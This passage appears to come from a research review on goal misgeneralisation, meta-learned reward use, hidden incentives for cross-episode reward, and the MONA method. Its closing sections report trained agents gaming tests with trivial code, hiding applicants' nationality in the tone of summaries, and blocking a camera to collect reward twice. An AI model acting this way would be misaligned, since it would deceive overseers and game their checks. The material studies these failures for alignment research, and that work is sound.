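Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference, with shape generally mattering more than colour. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross, most of them on one object and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The preferences were fairly consistent. When they gave each object a single score, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often for about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting. Each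 agent had only one seed, and Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the type of image-processing network they used. There is no good reason to expect one ranking of proxies to hold for all agents.

Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a value, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the goal object to a fixed level $L$. If training on one feature does not affect the others, the value of each feature $i$ of the goal changes by approximately

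$$\Delta v_i = \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}\,(L - v_g)$$

Here $v_g$ is the goal object's value before training, $s_i$ is how readily the network learns feature $i$, and the sum runs over the goal's features. Suppose $L$ is 5, and $s$ is 2 for shapes and 1 for colours. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 4 and "red" a value of 1. If the agent then trains on a red ring, "red" already supplies 1 of the 5, so training adds the remaining 4 as 3.2 to "ring" and 0.8 to "red". The agent still values crosses more than rings, although rings were its most recent goal. If it had trained only on the red ring, "ring" would have reached 4.

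In the previous section's two-parameter policy, the display likewise gained influence when its input was larger. If a reward display works like any other feature, its influence should depend on how easily the network learns to read it and on what the agent has already learned to value.

### Training against the proxy

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that the easy remedy suggested by the 2% result in CoinRun does not carry over to every game. They varied the share of *distinguishing* levels, in which pursuing the proxy reduces true reward. With ordinary training, agents in their versions of the corner maze and keys and chests misgeneralised until the share reached about 10%. In a maze where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent this.

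Rare levels have little effect on average return. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that when the share of levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy is no larger than the shortfall in return allowed in training, some policy that meets the training standard will pursue the proxy after deployment.

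Their remedy is *minimax-regret* training, in which an adversary picks the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and the policy learns to reduce it. Regret is the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's own. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can show it only levels with the cheese elsewhere, which raises the loss from 0.01 to up to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best true return under any mix of the available levels.

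Practical methods only approximate this by storing levels with high estimated regret and training on them repeatedly. One of them, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to make similar ones. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When ACCEL could use the exact best return for each level, which a designer would rarely know, it worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000. When it used the highest return seen so far instead, it did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests, because agents rarely reached a high return there and the regret estimates were too low.

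Other remedies act after the original training. Armstrong and colleagues, at the company Aligned AI, let their agent explore 50 of the changed CoinRun levels without reward. Their proprietary algorithm then produced two guesses at the reward function, "reach the coin" and "reach the right", and a person chose between them. After further training on the chosen guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, a clear improvement on 59.13%. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, although the paper's subtitle claims a solution. The agent in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) could ask an expert for its next move when it was unusually unsure what to do. This raised its score even when it asked rarely, but it often asked only after making a mistake.

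Minimax-regret training needs designers who can generate the distinguishing levels and score them correctly. When ACCEL started with no such levels, it succeeded only if its edits could create them. The method also penalises only goals that reduce true reward in some available level, so it would not push a policy away from pursuing an accurate reward signal.

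## Agents that must read their reward to know their task

The coin and maze agents could not see their reward and had little need to, because one fixed behaviour earned it in nearly every training level. Researchers have also trained agents on long series of tasks that look the same but reward different actions. No fixed behaviour works across these tasks, so the agent has to use the rewards it observes to find out which task it is in. The meta-learning objection to Turner's thesis is most plausible in this setting.

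### A memory that works out the task

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, introduced the method in the same month. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, call RL² the first landmark among meta-learners that work through memory. At each step a recurrent network receives the current observation, its own last action and the reward that followed:

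$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the network's memory. Learning happens at two speeds. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the parameters $\theta$ over many thousands of tasks to raise the total reward per task. Within a task, only the memory changes. The agent in RL² keeps its memory over several episodes of the same task and clears it when the task changes. After training, the researchers freeze $\theta$, so any improvement during a new task has to come from the memory.

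The simplest tasks are *bandits*, named after slot machines. Wang and colleagues used two arms, each with a fixed probability of giving a reward of 1, and drew new probabilities for every task. The network's only inputs were its last action, its last reward and the number of the pull. After 20,000 training tasks of 100 pulls each, the network, with its weights frozen, collected more reward than two standard hand-designed algorithms but less than the Gittins index, the theoretical benchmark for such problems. Duan and colleagues got similar results. With ten arms and 100 pulls, their network's average total reward was 83.5, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random choice.

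In another experiment, Wang and colleagues showed the agent two unfamiliar photographs, one worth 1 and the other −1, and let it choose between them up to ten times. The first choice was a guess. From the second choice on, a successful agent always picked the rewarded photograph. If its first guess was wrong, it must have worked out the right photograph from the −1 alone. With the best settings, 43% of training runs produced a successful agent.

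### Taking the reward input away

In a bandit, only the reward indicates which arm is better. When Wang and colleagues removed only the reward from the network's input, performance fell to chance on every bandit problem. This included one they called easy, in which one arm gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Guessing on that problem yields an average of 0.5 rewards per pull, compared with 0.9 for always choosing the better arm. Performance also fell to chance on a two-stage task, where the first choice only changes the odds of reaching the more rewarding second stage.

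In *MAMBA*, Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues (2024) ran the same check on a larger task called Rooms-3. The agent moves through a row of three small rooms, each with a goal in one of its corners. It sees its own coordinates but not the goals, which it has to reach in order from left to right. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −0.1 otherwise. The first two goals give their reward once per episode, while the last one keeps giving it as long as the agent stays there. A good agent searches the rooms in the first episode and goes straight to the remembered corners in the second.

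The agent's average return was 156.2 ± 1.7 with the reward in its input and 11.5 ± 1.4 without it. The lower return may have stayed above zero because an agent that cannot see its reward can still visit every corner, or wait in one corner of the last room, which will be the right corner a quarter of the time.

A reward of 0 can also be informative. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on recorded experience and then removed the previous reward from the model that infers the task. A simulated cheetah that had to work out its target speed did clearly worse, especially when it had to gather its own experience of a new task instead of using recordings supplied by the researchers. Performance also fell noticeably in a version with sparse rewards. A simulated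 robot looking for a goal on a half-circle lost little when it had recordings, but substantially more when it had to explore for itself. Most rewards in the sparse tasks are 0, and Qian and colleagues suggest that the pattern of when rewards occur still helps identify the task.

These ablations show that the agents use their reward input. In some cases this result was almost inevitable, because the agent cannot tell tasks apart without the reward, as Rimon and colleagues point out about Rooms-3. Removing the reward prevents an agent from learning its task, while falsifying it may lead the agent to learn the wrong one. The closest example of falsification is still the transformer that Sasnauskas and colleagues attacked.

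### How much evidence it takes to change a goal

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, proposed that the memory of an RL² agent acts as a belief about which task it is in. They used a bandit in which one arm always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0, with ten pulls per task. An RL² agent guesses on the first pull and then keeps to the rewarding arm, for an average total reward of 9.5 per task. Alver and Precup also trained an agent whose memory they wiped after every pull, but which received the task's identity as an input from the second pull on. It behaved the same way and also averaged 9.5. A belief about the task is therefore enough to produce the behaviour, although the memory may also hold other things.

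Bayes' rule gives the belief that an ideal agent would have. Suppose that either arm A pays with probability 0.9 and arm B with probability 0.1, or the reverse, as in the easy bandit. If the agent believes with probability $p$ that A is the better arm, then one unrewarded pull of A changes this to

$$P(A \text{ is better} \mid \text{no reward}) = \frac{0.1\,p}{0.1\,p + 0.9\,(1-p)}$$

When $p$ is 0.5, the new belief is 0.1, so a single failure makes B the better choice. If A was the better arm in 999 of every 1,000 training tasks, the agent starts at 0.999, or odds of 999 to 1 on A. Each unrewarded pull divides those odds by 9.

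| Unrewarded pulls of A | Belief in A, starting from 0.5 | Belief in A, starting from 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.991 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.925 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.578 |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 0.132 |

The second agent favours B only after A has failed four times. If A had been the better arm in all but one of a million tasks, it would take seven failures. If A had always been better, the agent would start with a probability of 1 that A is better, and no number of failures would lower it.

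On this account, an internalised goal and a goal by reference are two ends of one scale. An agent that starts at 1 pulls A whatever reward it observes, while an agent that starts at 0.5 takes its goal from the first reward it sees. The amount the task varied in training determines where an agent falls on the scale. The result of Hubinger's test with a falsified display can therefore depend on the length of the test. Suppose the display always shows 0 for A and 1 for B. In a test of four pulls, the agent that starts at 0.999 pulls A every time and appears to have an internalised goal. In a test of 20 pulls, it chooses B 16 times and appears to follow the display. A better measure would be the number of contrary rewards needed to change the agent's behaviour.

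The calculation assumes that training produces a nearly ideal agent. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a fully converged RL² agent as mimicking the Bayes-optimal policy, but real training can fall short. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, Duan and colleagues' network earned a reward of 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. The same network matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate it, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning rather than the network's capacity.

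Rare tasks are probably the hardest to learn from, for the same reason that rare levels are in the corner maze. If A is the worse arm in one task out of 1,000, an agent that always pulls A loses an average of only 0.08 per task, on a return of about 90. If training doesn't correct that loss, the agent will be closer to the internalised end than Bayes' rule implies.

Results on unfamiliar tasks fit the account only in part. Alver and Precup cite an RL² agent that learned to walk a simulated ant forwards but could not adapt to walking it backwards, as one would expect if it gave no initial probability to backward tasks. Wang and colleagues' agents did worse on bandits with independent arms if they had trained only on bandits whose arms had reward probabilities that summed to 1. Those agents had apparently built one fact about the tasks into their parameters and were reading the rest from their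 rewards, so a single agent can combine both kinds of goal. However, *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which a trained network adapted to bandits whose best arms were the opposite of those in training, which it could not have done if it had ruled such tasks out.

### Using reward as evidence and wanting it

An agent can use its reward as information without having reward as its goal. For example, the walking robot probably used past rewards to infer its speed. But in a two-armed bandit, an agent that aims to find the better arm must make the same pulls as one that aims to make the observed reward high. We therefore can't tell which goal the agent has from a high return, or from a collapse in performance when the reward input is removed.

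Wang and colleagues' most elaborate bandit is a clear case of reward serving as evidence. Of its 11 arms, one pays 5 and nine pay 1. The last arm pays between 0.1 and 1, and its payout encodes the position of the best arm, so 0.2 means the second arm. The agent has five pulls. After training, it pulled the coded arm first and then went directly to the best one. This strategy earns 20.55 on average, compared with 11 for trying the ordinary arms one by one until the best one turns up. The agent evidently used the coded payout to locate the best arm, not to judge how good the coded arm was. But an agent that wanted to maximize its total observed reward would make the same choices.

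Going further requires the observed reward to differ from the true reward. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, made the two differ during training, though their purpose was to encourage exploration. Their agent observed its reward in every episode, but the training update excluded rewards from the first few episodes of each task. They tested it in a grid world where the agent has to discover which squares give reward, kill it or block it. An ordinary RL² agent tended to find one goal square and stop exploring, while the modified agent achieved the best final results.

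In the early episodes, this agent's only reason to collect visible rewards is to learn from them. If it spent those episodes collecting rewards from a type of square it had already identified, while other types were left to investigate, this would be some evidence that it valued the number itself.

A sharper test would make the displayed reward conflict with other evidence about the task. The agent would choose between two arms and see a lamp and a reward display. In half of the training episodes, the lamp is off and the display is accurate, so the agent must read the display to find the better arm. In the other half, the lamp points to the better arm, and the display is stuck at 0 and surrounded by a red frame. Every update uses the true reward. The agent can learn that a framed display is useless, but it never sees a framed display that favours either arm, so training does not determine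 how it should respond to one.

At test, the lamp points to A, and the framed display shows 0 after pulls of A and 1 after pulls of B. Every episode, in training and at test, begins with one forced pull of each arm, so the agent sees both numbers before it chooses. An agent that uses the display only as evidence should choose A, because the frame means the display is broken, while an agent that wants high numbers should choose B.

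The agent might also choose B because it never learned what the frame meant. If Alver and Precup are right about the memory, the experimenter could check this by training a small classifier to read from it which arm the agent takes to be better. If the classifier shows that the agent takes A to be better but the agent keeps pulling B, that would be good evidence that it is pursuing the number. It would be less conclusive if the agent stayed with A, since it may only have learned to follow the lamp whenever it is on.

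### Numerical rewards in a language model's context

Language models can receive their rewards as text. In *in-context reinforcement learning*, a model with frozen parameters attempts a task several times, and each new prompt contains its earlier attempts and their scores. Recent experiments have given conflicting results on how much the scores matter.

Song and colleagues found that showing a model its rewards improves its performance. In one of their tests, GPT-4.1 had to combine four numbers to make 24, and the same model, with a different prompt, scored each step of its solutions from 0 to 3. After 50 rounds it had solved 90% of 100 problems at least once, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts. Setting every reward to 0 lowered performance in this game, in creative writing and in ScienceWorld, a set of science tasks in a text-based environment. But zeros mark every attempt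 as a failure, so reversed or random scores would have been a better test of whether the model was using the information.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran those controls in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* They gave Qwen-3.5-9B its earlier attempts at two sets of programming problems and at ScienceWorld, with true, reversed, random or no rewards. In all four conditions the model did better than it did without any history, and its performance curves were close together. Reversed rewards did slightly worse than true ones on the programming problems. The pattern held when the prompt told the model to explore, to exploit or to reason about the rewards.

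They then gave six models identical sets of earlier attempts at programming problems and changed only the rewards. Of the 360 model-problem pairs, 213 showed no improvement over attempts without history. Another 133 improved, but did at least as well with random or reversed rewards. Only the remaining 14 improved and did best with true rewards. This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because ties must have been common. If rewards had no effect and scores never tied, true rewards would still come first by luck in at least a third of the 147 pairs that improved, or about 49. The ties presumably came from problems where a model scored the same in every condition, which cannot reveal an effect of reward.

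A more sensitive measurement came from sampling 500 new programs per condition and counting how often Qwen-3.5-9B repeated its worst or best earlier attempt:

| What the prompt contained | Repeats of worst attempt | Repeats of best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Earlier attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Earlier attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with the reward of the counted attempt reversed | 3.0% | 1.6% |

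The model did read the rewards, and every change went in the direction that reinforcement learning would predict. Kwon and colleagues call the effect small. By their measure of how likely the model was to reproduce an attempt, adding a reward had at most 14% of the effect of showing the attempt. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list, with its reward unchanged, raised the rate at which the model repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%. Still, reversing one number nearly halved the rate at which the model repeated its best program.

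Even when the model saw the worst attempt with its true low score, it repeated that program more than three times as often as it would have produced it without seeing the program. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that a model infers its task from reward, because an ideal Bayesian agent would treat a failed program as a reason to try something else. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models mostly imitate what they are shown, and that this kind of learning is more like learning from examples than like reinforcement learning.

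The two teams used different models and measures. Song and colleagues' ablation curves show the best result so far, whereas Kwon and colleagues plotted the average score of each attempt. How much a model needs the reward to know its task probably matters as well. A programming problem comes with a description of the program required, which makes the reward partly redundant. Song and colleagues also asked a model to reproduce the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended. Scores were its only guide to the abstracts' content, and it kept improving over 200 attempts. Kwon and colleagues tested small and mid-range models, none known to have more than 100 billion parameters, so stronger models may respond differently.

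Even a strong response to the scores would be hard to interpret as a desire for reward, because the researchers often told the model to use the scores, and it may simply have been following instructions. In their ScienceWorld prompt, Kwon and colleagues told the model to imitate episodes with higher returns. In one of their instructions, Song and colleagues asked for the best response the model could produce based on its highest-scoring attempts.

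## Actions that raise reward in a later episode

The second experiment in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* measures how much an agent uses a side channel that raises its reward only in the next episode. Researchers then repeat the measurement with different kinds of population-based training, which trains many systems in parallel and copies the successful ones.

Hubinger proposed it because alignment schemes differ in how far ahead they need an agent to plan. In *amplification*, a person answers hard questions with the help of copies of an AI model, and in *debate*, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both depend heavily on *myopic* agents, which optimise only present reward and ignore effects on later steps or episodes. A debater that also optimised reward from future debates might, for instance, lose the current one on purpose to make the judge overconfident. Other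 schemes, such as learning a reward function from human feedback and then optimising it, need agents that plan far ahead.

The closest experiments are in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). An earlier version, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, appeared at a 2019 workshop a few months before Hubinger's list.

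### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

*Auto-induced distributional shift* happens when a learning system's own output changes the inputs it later receives. For example, a news site's recommender can become more accurate by learning to predict its current readers' clicks better, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Its designers presumably want the first, but both can produce the same accuracy score. Some shifts are welcome, such as when a collision alarm leads to fewer near-collisions.

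Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. If some readers are harder to predict than others, the recommender has an incentive to drive them away, but that incentive may stay hidden if the learning algorithm doesn't account for how its recommendations change the readership.

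A learner may fail to pursue an incentive because it lacks the capacity or experience to do so, so its behaviour alone can't show that the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests" so simple that any learner to which the incentive is revealed should pursue it.

### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

In the reinforcement-learning test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one:

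| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting pays 1/2 more than cooperating. But it also moves the agent to the upper row for the next step, which costs 1. An agent that always defects therefore gets −1/2 per step once the first step is over, and one that always cooperates gets 0. With $c_t$ equal to 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, the whole table is

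$$R_t = c_{t-1} - \tfrac{1}{2}c_t - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The agent is meant to be myopic, so it passes the test by defecting and fails if it mostly cooperates. Cooperating earns more reward in the long run, but it counts as failure because it represents any action that gives up present reward for more reward later.

The policy receives no observations and has one parameter, which sets the probability of defecting. It is trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, using a discount factor of 0, so each update counts only the current step's reward and every step is in effect its own episode.

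If the agent cooperates with probability $p$, its expected present reward is $c_{t-1} - p/2 - 1/2$, which falls at a rate of 1/2 as $p$ rises. The bonus for past cooperation, $c_{t-1}$, doesn't depend on the agent's current action, so on average it doesn't favour either action. The long-run average reward is $(p-1)/2$, which rises with $p$ at a rate of 1/2. A myopic policy gradient follows the slope of the present reward, and in the experiments such learners almost always passed.

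The second test has no actions, only predictions. Without any input, the learner predicts two numbers, whose spread depends on a hidden state $s$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$y_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, s\sigma^2), \qquad y_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 1)$$

The next state is 0 if the learner's prediction for $y_2$ exceeds 0.5, and 1 otherwise. Both $y_1$ and $y_2$ have a mean of 0, so predicting 0 for both minimises the current expected squared error. Predicting above 0.5 for $y_2$ increases the expected error on $y_2$, but makes $y_1$ exactly 0 on the next step.

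If $\sigma$ is 1 and the loss is the sum of the two squared errors, a learner that always predicts 0 has an average loss of 2 per step. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for $y_2$ has an average loss of about 1.25, because it adds 0.25 to the average squared error on $y_2$ and removes the average squared error of 1 on $y_1$. Ordinary gradient descent on the present loss passed this test too.

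### Selection between learners

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, leaving the rewards and the loss function as they were. This is a form of meta-learning, like the training of RL² agents, but its outer process selects among whole learners. It works as follows:

1. Train a population of learners in parallel for a fixed number of steps, called the interval.
2. Score every learner. In the unit tests, the score was the reward or negative loss on the last step of the interval.
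3. Replace the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%, including their parameters.
4. Randomly adjust the hyperparameters of all learners (settings of the training algorithm, here the learning rate), and start the next interval.

With this outer loop, learners in large populations often failed both tests, even though the inner algorithm remained fully myopic. Among populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, larger ones cooperated more. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, which selection can then copy. Shorter intervals between rounds of selection also increased cooperation. A small population or a long interval could keep the incentive hidden.

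Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms, one of which is that an outer loop can optimise over a longer period than the inner algorithm does. To isolate this mechanism, they replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE process that maximised the total reward over the last $T$ steps. Agents learned to cooperate only when $T$ was greater than 1.

This mechanism can't explain why population-based training caused failures at an interval of 1, where each score covers a single step. The second mechanism is a correlation between a learner's current and previous actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the last step, so it probably receives 0, while a habitual defector probably receives −1/2. Selection on a single step's reward therefore favours the cooperator, although defecting on that step would have given it a higher reward.

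A population of five agents with no inner learning shows how this works. All five have been cooperating when agent 1 switches to defecting. After every step, the best agent replaces the worst, with ties broken arbitrarily. Krueger and colleagues describe the first two steps, and the reward table determines the rest:

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3–5 | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
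| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | 1 replaces 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 2 replaces 1 |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 2 |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 2 |
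| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | No effect |

Each new defector benefits for one step from the cooperation before it. After that, its own past defection lowers its reward, and the cooperators replace it.

### A myopic algorithm that sometimes cooperates

Krueger and colleagues tested the second mechanism without an outer loop by using Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. With a discount factor of 0, each estimate was the average reward the agent had received after taking that action. The agent acted at random 10% of the time.

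If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would have an average reward of 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the agent would defect. But an agent tends to repeat itself, so most of its data on cooperating comes from runs of cooperation, where the reward is 0, and most of its data on defecting comes from runs of defection, where the reward is −1/2. The two actions can then look about equally good on average.

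In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. In a larger set of 30 runs that included these five, ten failed. Occasional defections gave a reward of 1/2 and raised the estimate for defecting until the agent switched to it. Repeated defection then lowered the estimate, and the agent went back to cooperating. The estimates for cooperating and defecting both hovered around −0.07. The pattern persisted after 50,000 steps, although Krueger and colleagues did not prove that it would last forever.

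The researchers had to contrive the agent's starting conditions to produce these failures. They gave it one artificial memory of defecting after a defection, with its reward of −1/2, and set the initial state as if it had just cooperated. Without an initialisation of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. The result proves that an algorithm that ignores future rewards can still settle on behaviour that raises them, but it is little evidence of how often this would happen in practice.

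### News readers and context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the reader clicks on something. Readers of that type then become more interested in the top article's type, and more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks.

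The simulation is built so that the readership shifts whichever algorithm trains the recommender. To test whether population-based training would increase the shift, the researchers ran 20 trials comparing 20 learners under selection every ten steps with 20 learners without selection, using the same random seeds. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also changed the readers' interests faster and further, and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader typically dominated.

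More accurate recommenders might shift their readers more for reasons unrelated to selection, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at equal accuracy. The selected learners shifted readers more than the others did when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. But the comparison is an imperfect control, because a more uniform readership is easier to predict, so accuracy is partly a result of the shift.

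The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, trains $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If $N$ is larger than the selection interval, no learner returns to a copy before selection. A learner's action can still raise later reward in a copy, but another learner receives that reward.

In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping reverses the effect of selection. A lone cooperator among defectors enters a copy of the environment where the previous learner defected, and gets −1. The learner that follows it defects and gets 1/2, while the rest get −1/2. Selection is therefore likely to remove the cooperator and duplicate the learner that followed it. Context swapping brought cooperation down to nearly the level of ordinary training in both unit tests, and in the Q-learning experiment no agent ended up mostly cooperating. The main exception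 was a population of ten with an interval of 1, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping failed in the recommender simulation. With selection, it did not significantly change how fast or how far the readership shifted, and without selection it mostly made learning harder. The copies start with identical readers, but their readerships diverge, so a recommender that suits one copy may be wrong for the next. Real readerships would differ at least as much, and people also talk to each other, which would violate the method's assumption that the copies do not influence one another.

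### An inner or an outer failure?

In the discussion beneath *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, a commenter doubted that maximising reward across episodes should count as an inner alignment failure. The commenter imagined a training scheme that randomises all of an agent's parameters whenever it fails at an episode's goal, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Parameters that help with future episodes are more likely to survive, so a long enough run should produce an agent that tries to succeed in future episodes, which is what the scheme selected for. The commenter later conceded that the argument doesn't hold for every algorithm, and gave gradient descent as an exception.

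Hubinger agrees that one could see this as more of an outer alignment problem, and considers it an important safety concern either way. Hubinger calls the behaviour an outer failure if it results from population-based training that explicitly favours performance across episodes, and an inner failure if ordinary training produces it without such selection. Hubinger finds the inner case quite plausible, because agents that care about more than one episode may be simpler or easier to find in training.

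Applying this division requires knowing what training selects for, which is not obvious from what the designers call an episode. *Two concepts of an "episode"* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes the *intuitive episode*, a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess, at the end of which designers give reward, from the *incentivised episode*, the period over which training actively penalises a model for failing to optimise. The two can differ unintentionally. If 1,000 agents each play 100 games and the designers keep the one that does best in the last game, this creates some pressure to sacrifice early games for the last one, even if every update within a game is myopic.

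By this standard, the failures under population-based training are outer failures. The Q-learning failures are harder to classify, because nobody meant to reward effects on later steps and the discount factor ruled out any direct credit for them, but once the agent was cooperating, the algorithm's averages favored more cooperation. Carlsmith counts this as an incentive created by training, though a counterintuitive one, which seems right.

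None of these results is a clear case of inner misalignment. The unit tests could hardly have produced one, because a policy with a single parameter and no observations can't represent future reward, let alone aim at it. Passing a unit test means only that the algorithm did not push the policy towards cooperation. It doesn't guarantee that the same algorithm would give a large network a myopic goal.

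An inner failure would need a goal that extends beyond the episode without reducing reward during training. In Carlsmith's example, a model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes might learn the goal of maximising coins over all time, and both goals could earn the same reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, a goal that includes the next step's reward would earn less, because acting on it lowers the current reward by 1/2. Policy-gradient updates therefore discourage it.

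This suggests training a capable agent in episodes that cannot affect one another, then freezing its parameters and adding a channel to the next episode at test time. If the agent gave up present reward to use the channel, training pressure could not explain its choice. The agent would also have to know about the channel, since otherwise it would not use it, whatever its goal. Hubinger similarly suggested giving the model information that makes the extra reward obvious even to a naive planner. Language models can read a description of such a channel, and a later post, *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, discusses the prisoner's dilemma test for them.

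### Removing the incentive to prepare for later reward

Later work has tried to keep the benefits of myopic training without producing agents that are useless at long tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to choose each action only for the reward it brings on that step:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\right]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward from the task, and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer in advance.

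MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action makes a later reward easier to get. Farquhar and colleagues analysed *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could do better by controlling that thing directly. They proved that a MONA agent has such incentives over its present state, reward and approval but not over later states and rewards, while an ordinary agent has them over all of these. The later steps in this analysis are within the same episode, but actions that raise reward in a later episode work in the same way.

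In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model rated the tests for correctness, and the code earned reward for passing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced trivial tests and code that did little more than pass them. MONA used the same rewards but did not use the code's reward to train the model's test writing. The resulting model earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

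Myopia alone does not explain why the model writes good tests, because it only removes the incentive to write easy ones. In an interview with Daniel Filan, David Lindner, who worked on MONA, attributed the rest of the effect mainly to the rater, which probably gave higher scores to more comprehensive tests although its instructions covered only correctness.

In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then used the summaries to decide on the applications. Nationality perfectly predicted the correct answer in the artificial data, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the stated nationality, the ordinarily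 trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not. The MONA model also scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

In the third experiment, a grid world, an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the original team's data for agents trained with a neural network. The ordinary agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

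That approval represented a perfect overseer's judgment and was calculated from a policy that already behaved well. Heath replaced it with an approval model learned from data. The best version also showed no hacking, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The agent had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it had probably learned little, and the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety.

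Approval has to depend on whether a plan looks good before anyone sees how it turns out. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also tried letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and using the result as approval for the summary. The summarising model again learned to hint at nationality, because its hints influenced the frozen copy's decisions. The drawback of judging plans in advance is that an overseer will not approve a brilliant move whose point nobody can see yet.

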